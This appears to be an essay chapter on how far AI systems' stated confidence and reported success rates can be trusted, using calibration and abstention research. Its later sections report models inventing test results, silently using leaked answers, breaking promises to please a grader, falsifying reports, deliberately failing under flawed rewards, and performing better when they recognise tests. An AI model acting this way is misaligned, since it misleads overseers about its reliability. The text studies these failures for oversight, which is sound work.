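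### When the system itself changes

An operator may change a model's settings to save money without thinking of it as a new system. Two commonly changed settings are *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested how such changes affect coverage. They ran eight small models on four benchmarks under 12 settings, which combined three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. The models and questions stayed the same throughout.

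In the main test, the researchers ran every model at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. They set the threshold under either that setting or one of the other 11. The table gives averages over the eight models, and its last column uses each model's worst mismatch.

| Benchmark | Same setting | Average of other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
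| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

For example, the assistant answered the clinic's dose question with 70% for 5 mg, 18% for 50 mg and 7% for 10 mg, and the clinic kept every dose with at least 4%. If each dose is a single token, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 93%, 6% and 1%. The clinic's rule would then drop 10 mg, even though the assistant has no new information about the drug.

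The effect varied between models, and some mismatches raised coverage, so an operator can't apply a standard correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that failures occurred mostly at low temperatures and that low precision could make them worse. A simple remedy is to calculate a threshold for every setting that might be used and apply the most cautious one. On MMLU-Pro, this brought average coverage to about 92%, with sets averaging 7.5 answers, compared with 7.1 when the threshold came from the matching setting. The small increase is weak reassurance, because these questions have at most ten options and the models could exclude only about three of them even with matched settings. The remedy also covers only settings that somebody has tested.

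When an assistant reports its own reliability, "I" therefore has to mean the model together with these settings. In the dose example, 5 mg is the top answer at both temperatures, so an assistant that always gives its top answer has the same success rate as before. But its confidence in that answer has risen from 70% to 93%. If 70% was calibrated, the assistant is now overconfident by 23 points. After a change in settings, an old record may therefore still predict how often the assistant is right but be useless for judging its stated confidence. The report should name the model version, precision and temperature, and the operator should grade a new sample after changing any of them. An assistant can't be expected to supply these details, since it may have no way of knowing its settings.

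### Abstaining instead of relying on similar cases

All of these repairs use past cases that are similar in some respect to the new one, or new cases that somebody grades. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a kind of learning whose guarantee doesn't require such similarity. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each question it must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and then learn the right answer. It can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and it must make no errors, apart from a small chance of failure when observations are noisy.

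Suppose an assistant has four hypotheses about a drug:

- Everyone takes 10 mg.
- Children take 5 mg and adults 10 mg.
- Children and people over 65 take 5 mg, and everyone else 10 mg.
- People with kidney disease take 5 mg, and everyone else 10 mg.

The first question is about a healthy 40-year-old. All four hypotheses give 10 mg, so the assistant can answer correctly without any graded cases. The second question is about a healthy child. The hypotheses give different doses, so the assistant abstains, and a pharmacist says 5 mg. This eliminates the first and last hypotheses. The third question is about a healthy 70-year-old. The two remaining hypotheses give different doses, so the assistant abstains again, and the pharmacist says 10 mg. Only the second hypothesis remains, so the assistant can answer every later question.

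For k hypotheses, with answers that are free of noise, the proof is short:

1. The true hypothesis always gives the right answer, so the learner never eliminates it.
2. The learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. The true one is among them, so the answer is right.
3. The learner abstains only when they disagree, and the right answer then eliminates at least one.
4. It can eliminate at most k − 1 hypotheses before only the true one is left, so it abstains at most k − 1 times.

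The proof doesn't depend on which questions arrive or in what order. Unlike a success rate, the guarantee therefore still holds when the mix of questions changes, even if an opponent chooses them or users bring harder ones because the assistant has done well. It no longer holds if the handbook is revised, because the learner may have already eliminated the hypothesis that is now true.

This method requires the list to include the true hypothesis. If the right dose for a healthy 40-year-old is 7 mg, all four hypotheses give the same wrong answer, so the assistant answers 10 mg instead of abstaining. It would discover the problem only if it abstained on some other question and the pharmacist's answer matched none of the hypotheses. A longer list is more likely to include the true hypothesis, but it can also lead to more abstentions.

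Avoiding every mistake can require a very large number of abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers cases in which exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs has the answer "yes". A learner that always guesses "no" until corrected makes at most one mistake, while one that must never be wrong may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. If one of about a million drug combinations is dangerous, the learner that must never be wrong might send nearly all of them to a pharmacist. The learner that guesses "no" would send none, but it would label the dangerous combination safe.

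Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study the options in between. Suppose a learner has 100 hypotheses about yes-or-no questions and may make one mistake. It abstains only when at least ten hypotheses support each answer, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each abstention then eliminates at least ten hypotheses, and a mistake leaves at most nine, after which the learner returns to the strict rule. It needs fewer than 20 abstentions instead of up to 99, provided it finds out when it has made its mistake. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) drops the requirement that some hypothesis fit the data. It measures the learner against another that may abstain often but makes few mistakes, which is a weaker guarantee than never being wrong.

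Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on AI alignment, proposes this kind of learning for settings where one wrong prediction could be catastrophic, but notes that such guarantees are hard to prove beyond small sets of hypotheses and simple linear rules. A language model doesn't have a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth. An operator could use several models as the hypotheses and abstain whenever they disagree, but the guarantee would require one of them to be right on every question. Different models tended to fail the same questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. If the operator's models share a mistake, they may all agree on a wrong dose, and the assistant will give it to the nurse.

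## What AI systems' estimates of their own success track

If an assistant puts its chance of getting a drug dose right at 40%, it can decline to answer and refer the nurse to a pharmacist. This helps only if the estimate reflects the assistant's chance of getting that particular question right. An estimate of 80% might instead match its success rate on medical questions, on questions that resemble its training examples, or on questions that it answers the same way every time, and these rates can differ widely. Researchers can find out which rate a system's estimates match by collecting many estimates and comparing them with the success rate in each class. Experiments since 2022 provide much of the evidence, although few describe their results in terms of reference classes.

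### Predictions that carried over from trivia

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and took the share of correct answers as the true value. Models trained only on trivia could still predict to a useful degree which arithmetic, story-completion and programming questions they would get right, but the probabilities they gave no longer matched their success rates.

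The models' ranking of questions by likely success therefore carried over to new subjects better than their overall level of confidence did. We would expect this if the models had learned signs of difficulty that many subjects share, but had learned only from trivia how often those signs accompany a wrong answer.

Such signs may reflect the question's difficulty more than the model's own ability, since questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. To check, the team compared two models of about equal ability that were trained on different text. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the team added relevant source material to a trivia question or a good hint to a maths problem, so it wasn't just a fixed rate for each subject.

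### Accuracy near the training questions, consistency elsewhere

In September 2026, Yax and colleagues examined what this kind of training teaches a model. They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the much newer Qwen3.5. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on multiple-choice questions in medicine, academic subjects or arithmetic, and held back whole topics, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, for testing.

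On the held-back topics, the correlation between the models' stated percentages and their actual accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

A prediction can correlate with accuracy because it tracks accuracy, or because it tracks something that usually goes with it. The team's main candidate was *output consistency*, which measures how far the model's probabilities concentrate on one option:

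consistency = 1 − H / log M.

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one. Accuracy on a question is the probability the model assigns to the right option. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictions correlated with each measure on held-out topics from the subject it trained on.

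| Test questions (four options) | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic result probably reflects how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-back topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set included harder multiplication and easy addition. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their success in medicine or academic subjects, their predictions tracked consistency instead. Predictions by models trained on medicine or academic subjects tracked consistency in every subject tested.

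The same pattern held for individual questions. Yax and colleagues used embeddings to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. The farther a question was from them, the more the predictions moved away from accuracy and towards consistency (correlation 0.49).

When a model is trained to predict its own success, its predictions fit one of two reference classes, depending on how close the question is to the training data. Close to that data, the class is graded questions that resemble the current one, and the model's weights store its track record on them. Yax and colleagues compare this to third-person knowledge, because an observer who had seen the grades could make the same estimate. Further away, the class is questions on which the model's answers are about as consistent as they are on the current one, which they compare to first-person knowledge.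 The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

#### Errors made with confidence

A competent model is usually right when it strongly favours an option, so its consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy. But training text contains mistakes, and a model can learn to favour a false claim as strongly as a true one.

Suppose the assistant gives 97% to one of four doses and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88. If the favoured dose is right, its accuracy on the question is 97%, and if one of the others is right, its accuracy is 1%. A prediction that depends only on consistency has to be the same in both cases. If the favoured dose is right on nine such questions in ten, the best single prediction is

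0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 87%.

This figure is calibrated over questions answered with that level of consistency, but the nurse can't use it to identify which one in ten answers has the wrong dose.

Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own success in medicine never fell below 25%, the success rate of a random guess among four options, even though its accuracy was close to zero on many questions. A model that can't choose between four options has a 25% chance of being right, and its consistency can't fall any lower to show that it is less accurate than a random guess.

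These models answered without written reasoning, so the results may not apply to larger models that work through a problem first. Fedorova and colleagues used written reasoning to correct confidence estimates and found that it can contain other warning signs.

#### Asking about effort instead

Researchers can also get more information by asking a model about something other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven aspects of each attempt from 1 to 10, including confidence, effort and ability. The models included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash.

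For most models, ratings of low effort or high ability picked out right answers better than ratings of high confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This probably overstates the benefit, because the team used the same results to choose the best of seven ratings for each model.

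Self-rated effort was the most informative rating on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while self-rated ability and confidence worked better on tasks that mainly required recall. So an operator has to decide which kind of task a question is before choosing a self-rating to use.

### Nine contracts with past results in view

A model might estimate its success better if it could see its own track record. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without a record to consult, every model was overconfident on 1,140 ordinary Python tasks, though most were better than chance at telling tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't.

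Their main experiment offered tasks as paid contracts:

1. They found 271 tasks that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed.
2. They wrote out every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. There are 2⁹ = 512 of these. They then filled each place with a random task of the right kind.
3. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A right solution to an accepted task earned $1, and a wrong one cost $1.
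4. The model saw the result of each accepted contract, and all earlier contracts stayed in view.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the team had built the sequences, so it replaced the tasks that didn't fit them.

Because every sequence appears once, exactly half the tasks at each position are solvable, whatever came before. A model could therefore learn the base rate from its past results, but it could judge whether the next contract was solvable only from the task itself, so the design separates two skills that most tests mix together.

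Every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's average barely changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell somewhat, and by the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the contracts it was offered. It did not get better at telling which contracts it would complete, but its profits rose because it turned down more of them. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mostly for the same reason.

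A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, however well it ranks the tasks. If it uses the same ranking to accept 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns

0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract.

The models' decisions closely matched their stated confidence. Each tended to accept contracts above some confidence level and decline the rest. They were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could lead to many more refusals. An overseer who looked only at stated confidence would have underestimated how much some models changed their decisions.

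#### What eight results can teach

A prediction above 50% at the ninth contract isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model begins with a prior worth 20 tasks at an 80% success rate, and then solves four of eight. Partial pooling gives

(16 + 4) / (20 + 8) = 71%.

Whether 71% is reasonable depends on the evidence for the 80%. These models were already overconfident on ordinary Python tasks, so they probably started too high. The instructions had also warned them that some contracts were very hard and that failing an accepted contract indicated overconfidence. Eight results are too few for Roush's rule, which requires a success rate at each level of confidence.

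The record the models could see was also incomplete, because it covered only contracts they accepted. In the example above, 70% of accepted tasks succeed even though only 50% of offered tasks are solvable. A model that took its visible success rate as the rate for all offers would predict 70%, which is correct for "tasks I accepted" but 20 points too high for "tasks I am offered". This could explain some of the lasting overconfidence among the profitable models. It can't explain GPT-4.1's overconfidence, because that model's profit stayed near zero, which means its accepted contracts failed about as often as they succeeded.

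### Reviewing a finished solution

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which take many steps and usually require changes to several files. After each attempt, a fresh copy of the same model estimated the chance that the repair was right. It could read the changed code but not run it.

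| Model | Mean prediction | Actual success | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The last column shows what each model would have scored by giving its actual overall success rate as its estimate for every task. All three did much worse than that. Their discrimination was close to chance, but the estimates are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5.

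A prediction of 73% clearly doesn't match the success rate for "repairs I attempt", though it may be closer to the rate for "code that looks sensible when I read it". In one task, one of the three models, possibly GPT-5.2-Codex, had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Its estimate before any attempt was a 45% chance of success, and its explanation included the risk of not finding the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a plausible repair, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

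Predictions made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so the model was no better at telling them apart. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad repairs, but that difference could also be chance.

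Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these shared predictions were right. An operator who had abstained only when the models disagreed would have let most of the failures through.

#### Estimates during the work

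Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The later average was much closer to its 27% success rate, but its AUROC was only 0.52. Its confidence fell further in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed.

Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern in ten OpenAI and Anthropic models working on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The two experiments used different models, tasks and instructions, so an overseer shouldn't assume that confidence usually rises or falls during a long task.

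A single attempt is also a noisy test of any estimate. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on Qwen3.5 models on four scientific tasks, running each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

This limits how well an agent's estimates can separate successes from failures. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 60% chance of success and the other half a 20% chance. An agent that knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.71 when each task is tried once. The scores of 0.51 to 0.58 are therefore poor, but closer to the best possible result than they seem.

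### Recalibrating without telling good repairs from bad

An operator can correct an overconfident model by fitting a curve to its graded predictions. Kaddour and colleagues used *Platt scaling*, which replaces a stated confidence s with

1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs)),

and chooses the numbers a and b that make the actual results most probable. This cut GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Asking it to look for bugs had only cut the error to 0.30.

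But the correction couldn't make the model better at telling good repairs from bad. As long as b is positive, the correction keeps the repairs in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The original predictions were nearly as high for failures as for successes, so the best value of b is small and the curve is almost flat. If the two groups had the same spread of predictions, the correction would give 35% for every repair, as the base-rate reporter does.

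The 35% also comes from the 100 graded tasks rather than from any information in the model about its own ability. On new tasks where the model succeeds 70% of the time, the corrected figure would be about 35 points too low. Even on similar tasks, the error would probably exceed 0.01, since the paper describes no separate set of tasks for testing the curve.

### Harder tasks and stronger models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open-weight models to estimate beforehand how they would do on two sets of *terminal tasks*, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The models were GLM-5.2, a large model with 744 billion parameters; Qwen3.5-9B, a small model; and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal work. They ran each model up to 32 times per task, so the measured success rates depend much less on luck than rates from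 a single attempt.

| Model | Success, easier set | Overconfidence | Success, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Overconfidence grew on the harder set for every model, but only by 2 or 3 points. With about 100 tasks in each set, a change this small could easily be due to chance. Although the models' predictions were too high on both sets, they reflected most of the increase in difficulty. Tmax-9B's success rate dropped by about 24 points, and its average prediction dropped by about 22.

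A model can also become less overconfident while its predictions barely change. On the easier set, Tmax-9B's average prediction was about 77%, close to Qwen3.5-9B's 80%, but its overconfidence was 16 points lower, mainly because it solved more tasks. The same may happen as newer models replace the three in the software-repair experiment. If success rates rise and predictions stay the same, overconfidence will shrink even if the newer models are no better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

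How well the models' predictions matched their own performance varied by task. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 tries, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another, both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times in 32 tries and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded. The 88% prediction was about right for "tasks like this, done by a strong model" but far too high for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model.

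### How often models guess when they don't know

The newest evidence concerns whether models abstain, not what percentage they state. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on its AA-Omniscience test and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

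In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, but Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort.

A model's guessing rate is the share of the questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. This differs from its error rate in ordinary use, which also depends on how many questions it gets right. Suppose a model has a guessing rate of 60%. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, it answers 12 wrongly and abstains on 8, so 87% of the answers it gives are right. If it answers 95 correctly, it answers 3 wrongly and abstains on 2, so 97% of its answers are right. The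 guessing rate covers only questions the model didn't get right, so a nurse can't tell whether it applies to her question without knowing whether the model got it right.

A model that guesses often may still have a sense of its own limits. It might estimate its chance of being right at about 30% and answer anyway, because its training rewarded right answers and didn't penalise wrong ones. Guessing rates differ widely between models, so a capable model doesn't have to guess often. The fact that GPT-6.2 Astra answered a question is weaker evidence that it knew the answer than an overseer might assume.

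### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better percentages by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever scores well. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced a method called RLCR that scores each answer together with its stated confidence c:

- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)²
- a wrong answer earns −c².

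If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals p, its probability of being correct. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so better answers also increase the reward.

The 1 for a right answer is essential. Without it, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p). A model with a 30% chance of being right would then expect −0.21 for an honest attempt, but could get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. For example, the confidence penalty must not outweigh the reward for a right answer. If the penalty counts double, the model with a 30% chance again does better by failing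 on purpose. They found that models learned to fail on purpose on real datasets under some flawed rewards.

Training feedback shows only whether each answer was right, not the probability that it would be right. The model therefore learns success rates for groups of training problems that it can't distinguish, and those groups become the reference classes for the percentages it gives.

#### From mathematics to other subjects

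In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared RLCR with four other reward methods. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, other | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other |
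|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 points | 47 points | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 14 | 31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ReDoubt | 17 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| CoCA | 20 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| DCPO | 12 | 32 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| C3RL | 28 | 48 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Four of the five methods made the model much better calibrated on other subjects as well as on mathematics. RLCR reduced calibration error by 20 points in mathematics and 16 points on other subjects. But the model started out worse on the other subjects, so its error there was still 31 points.

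Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, carried over less well. RLCR raised AUROC by 10 points in mathematics but only 4 on other subjects, and CoCA raised it by 9 points in mathematics and 1 on other subjects. This suggests that much of the transfer was a general tendency to state lower percentages, which helps an overconfident model in any subject but doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. On the other subjects, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.31 (lower is better). Giving every question in a test the model's overall success rate on that test would have scored 0.25 or less.

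The trained percentages also varied too little with difficulty within mathematics. After RLCR, accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10 points lower.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the confidence levels the model stated before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models nearly always stated high confidence, and gave a figure below 50% for fewer than 5% of answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the percentages a model outputs, so a model that almost never outputs 30% is almost never rewarded for doing so when 30% would be right.

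The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each problem and labels each answer with the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 that were right, and 1 if this answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 20% were right, a right answer gets a label of 60% and a wrong one 10%. The labels average 20%, matching the success rate on the problem, but still separate right answers from wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each label, so it learns to use the whole scale.

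With this extra stage, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14 to 9 points in mathematics and from 31 to 18 on other subjects. AUROC rose to 0.86 in mathematics but only to 0.71 elsewhere. The method also helped a small Google model, Gemma4-E2B, but these results don't show how well it would work on the largest systems. An error of 18 points outside mathematics is still large enough to matter for a dose, so a clinic using a model trained this way would need to grade the model's answers to dose questions before relying on its percentages.

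## Whether an overseer can rely on a reported success rate

When a clinic itself grades its AI assistant's answers about drug doses, it knows how the success rate was calculated. More often, the rate comes from the assistant or from a company that benefits from a high rate.

Suppose the assistant's true success rate on dose questions is 65%, but a nurse who asks for a dose in Portuguese is shown a higher figure. The assistant may be *mistaken*, stating 80% because it can't tell which doses it gets wrong. The operator may have picked a *flattering class*, accurately quoting the 94% rate for questions in Portuguese. Or the assistant may have *shaped* its report, giving whatever figure is most likely to please her or stop her from checking. Detecting each problem requires different evidence.

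| Check | Mistaken report | Flattering class | Shaped report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade new questions of the kind the report names | The rate differs from the report | The rate holds up | The rate may hold up if the system recognises the check |
| Grade new questions of the kind the overseer will ask | The rate differs | The rate is lower | The rate may again hold up if the system recognises the check |
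| Change only what the system believes about its reader or grader | The report stays the same | The report stays the same | The report changes |

Most measured overconfidence has more than one possible explanation. A model that misjudges its ability could be overconfident by the same amount as one that has learned that people like confident answers.

Evidence about what the system believed can also distinguish a mistake from a deception. The MASK test establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate on MASK for that model than for other recent Claude models. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that claims such as "the moon landing was faked" were false, but it judged them low-harm and asserted them when instructed to.

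Another case in the card is closer to a reliability report. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, in a session where it had no way to run code. It then told the user, "In my runs v2 wins decisively." Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and its output for those words included "never actually ran it in the session". If the translation is accurate, the model knew it was inventing the result. Anthropic mostly examined conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, so the case shows that this happens but not how often.

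### True rates for convenient classes

A flattering reference class is hard to fault because its success rate is accurate. If the assistant really is right on 94% of Portuguese questions, its success rate on new ones will stay near 94%, whereas the rate for a class that stood out by luck tends to fall as new answers come in.

An overseer can sometimes recover what the operator left out. If a class makes up a share s of the log and has success rate r, and the overall rate is q, the rate for everything else is

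(q − sr) / (1 − s).

An operator might advertise a rate of 91% "on everything except drug doses", which covers 960 of the 1,000 questions. With the overall rate of 90%, the formula gives about 65% for the remaining 40. The formula also gives 89.8% for questions that aren't in Portuguese, but that rate doesn't show how reliable the AI is on doses. The clinic has to name the class it cares about and ask for the rate on that class.

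The same problem arises when a company decides which findings to publish. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The model reported that the figures it checked matched the data, and that its reservations were about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, staff had grouped one published incident with two similar observations that the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe those two, and considered neither as concerning as the published one. An outside reader could have verified every published number without learning that the other two existed.

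A reference class can also make a system look more reliable than it is because of how the system succeeded. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions had been left somewhere in the files. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70% of the time. Its solutions may well have been right, but a success rate that includes them will be too high for tasks where no answer has been leaked.

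### What a proper scoring rule rewards

An overseer can discourage false percentages by scoring them. Suppose a system believes that its answer has a chance p of being right and states a confidence c. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the probability the system reports, and it is zero when c equals p. If a system estimates its chance of success at 65%, its expected score is 0.23 if it reports 65% and 0.31 if it reports 94%. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*. They give a system that is optimizing its score a reason to report its real estimate.

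The second term depends on the question. An honest system's expected score is 0.23 on a question it has a 65% chance of getting right, and 0.06 on one where its chance is 94%. Anyone who can choose which questions count can therefore improve the score by leaving out dose questions, without stating a false percentage. An overseer can remove this incentive for the system by scoring every question it skips as 0.25, the score for stating 50%, because an honest percentage never has a worse expected score. This rule doesn't stop an operator from choosing an easy set of questions.

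The score also rewards the probability that the *grader marks the answer right*. Suppose the grader passes every right dose and, through haste, half of the wrong ones. An answer with a 65% chance of being right then has a chance of

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 82.5%

of passing, and the best confidence to state is 82.5%. The rule is working as designed, but the system is now predicting the grader's verdict.

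### When approval takes the place of truth

Training can change the answers as well as the percentages. Suppose the assistant could instead write in a more persuasive style, so that only 60% of its answers are right but the grader approves nine in ten of the wrong ones. The grader would approve 96% of these answers, so training on approval would favour that style. The success rate logged by the same grader would rise from 82.5% to 96% while the true rate fell from 65% to 60%.

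Whether models learn to pursue approval in general is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, from a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
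2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy does what it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

The researchers used training rather than instructions to convey preferences, because a capable model might take a preference stated in its instructions as a test and act accordingly. They also checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, each trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

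The team then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The first preferences were about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then was given a task it could finish only by using that tool. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. In a test about falsifying reports to regulators, the gap between the two conditions was also small early in training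 and large later.

These models weren't the released o3, and most of the tests involved code. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before. Even so, a gap that grows from 16 to 78 points is hard to explain by the method alone. Højmark and colleagues also found that other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, did not adequately account for the coding style results.

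The experiments didn't involve stated confidence or success rates, but they are relevant to both. An overseer who saw only the 9% would see a good record of honesty. That record would be accurate for tasks where the model believes the grader rewards honesty, but it would predict little about tasks where the model believes something else. For such a model, beliefs about the grader are a relevant feature of the reference class, and topic labels don't capture them.

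Anthropic found that at the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding tasks, although the instructions hadn't mentioned one. At the end of training, it mentioned a grader in about 5% of exercises related to alignment. Anthropic doesn't think the model was exploiting the grader in most of these cases, so a mention of a grader is only weak evidence that a report was shaped for the grader.

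### Tests that a system can recognise

A test predicts success in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. If it can recognise tests, the expected difference between its test score and its success rate in use is

A success rate measured on tests can mislead an overseer if the AI performs differently when it suspects a test. If its chance of success depends only on whether it suspects a test, its success rate on tests exceeds its success rate on real questions by (share of tests it recognises − share of real questions it mistakes for tests) × (success rate when it suspects a test − success rate when it doesn't).

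Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of test questions and mistakes 10% of real questions for tests. Suppose also that it is right 95% of the time when it suspects a test, perhaps because it checks its work, and 85% of the time otherwise. It would then score 93% on the test and 86% in use. Adding more test questions would make the 93% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 86%.

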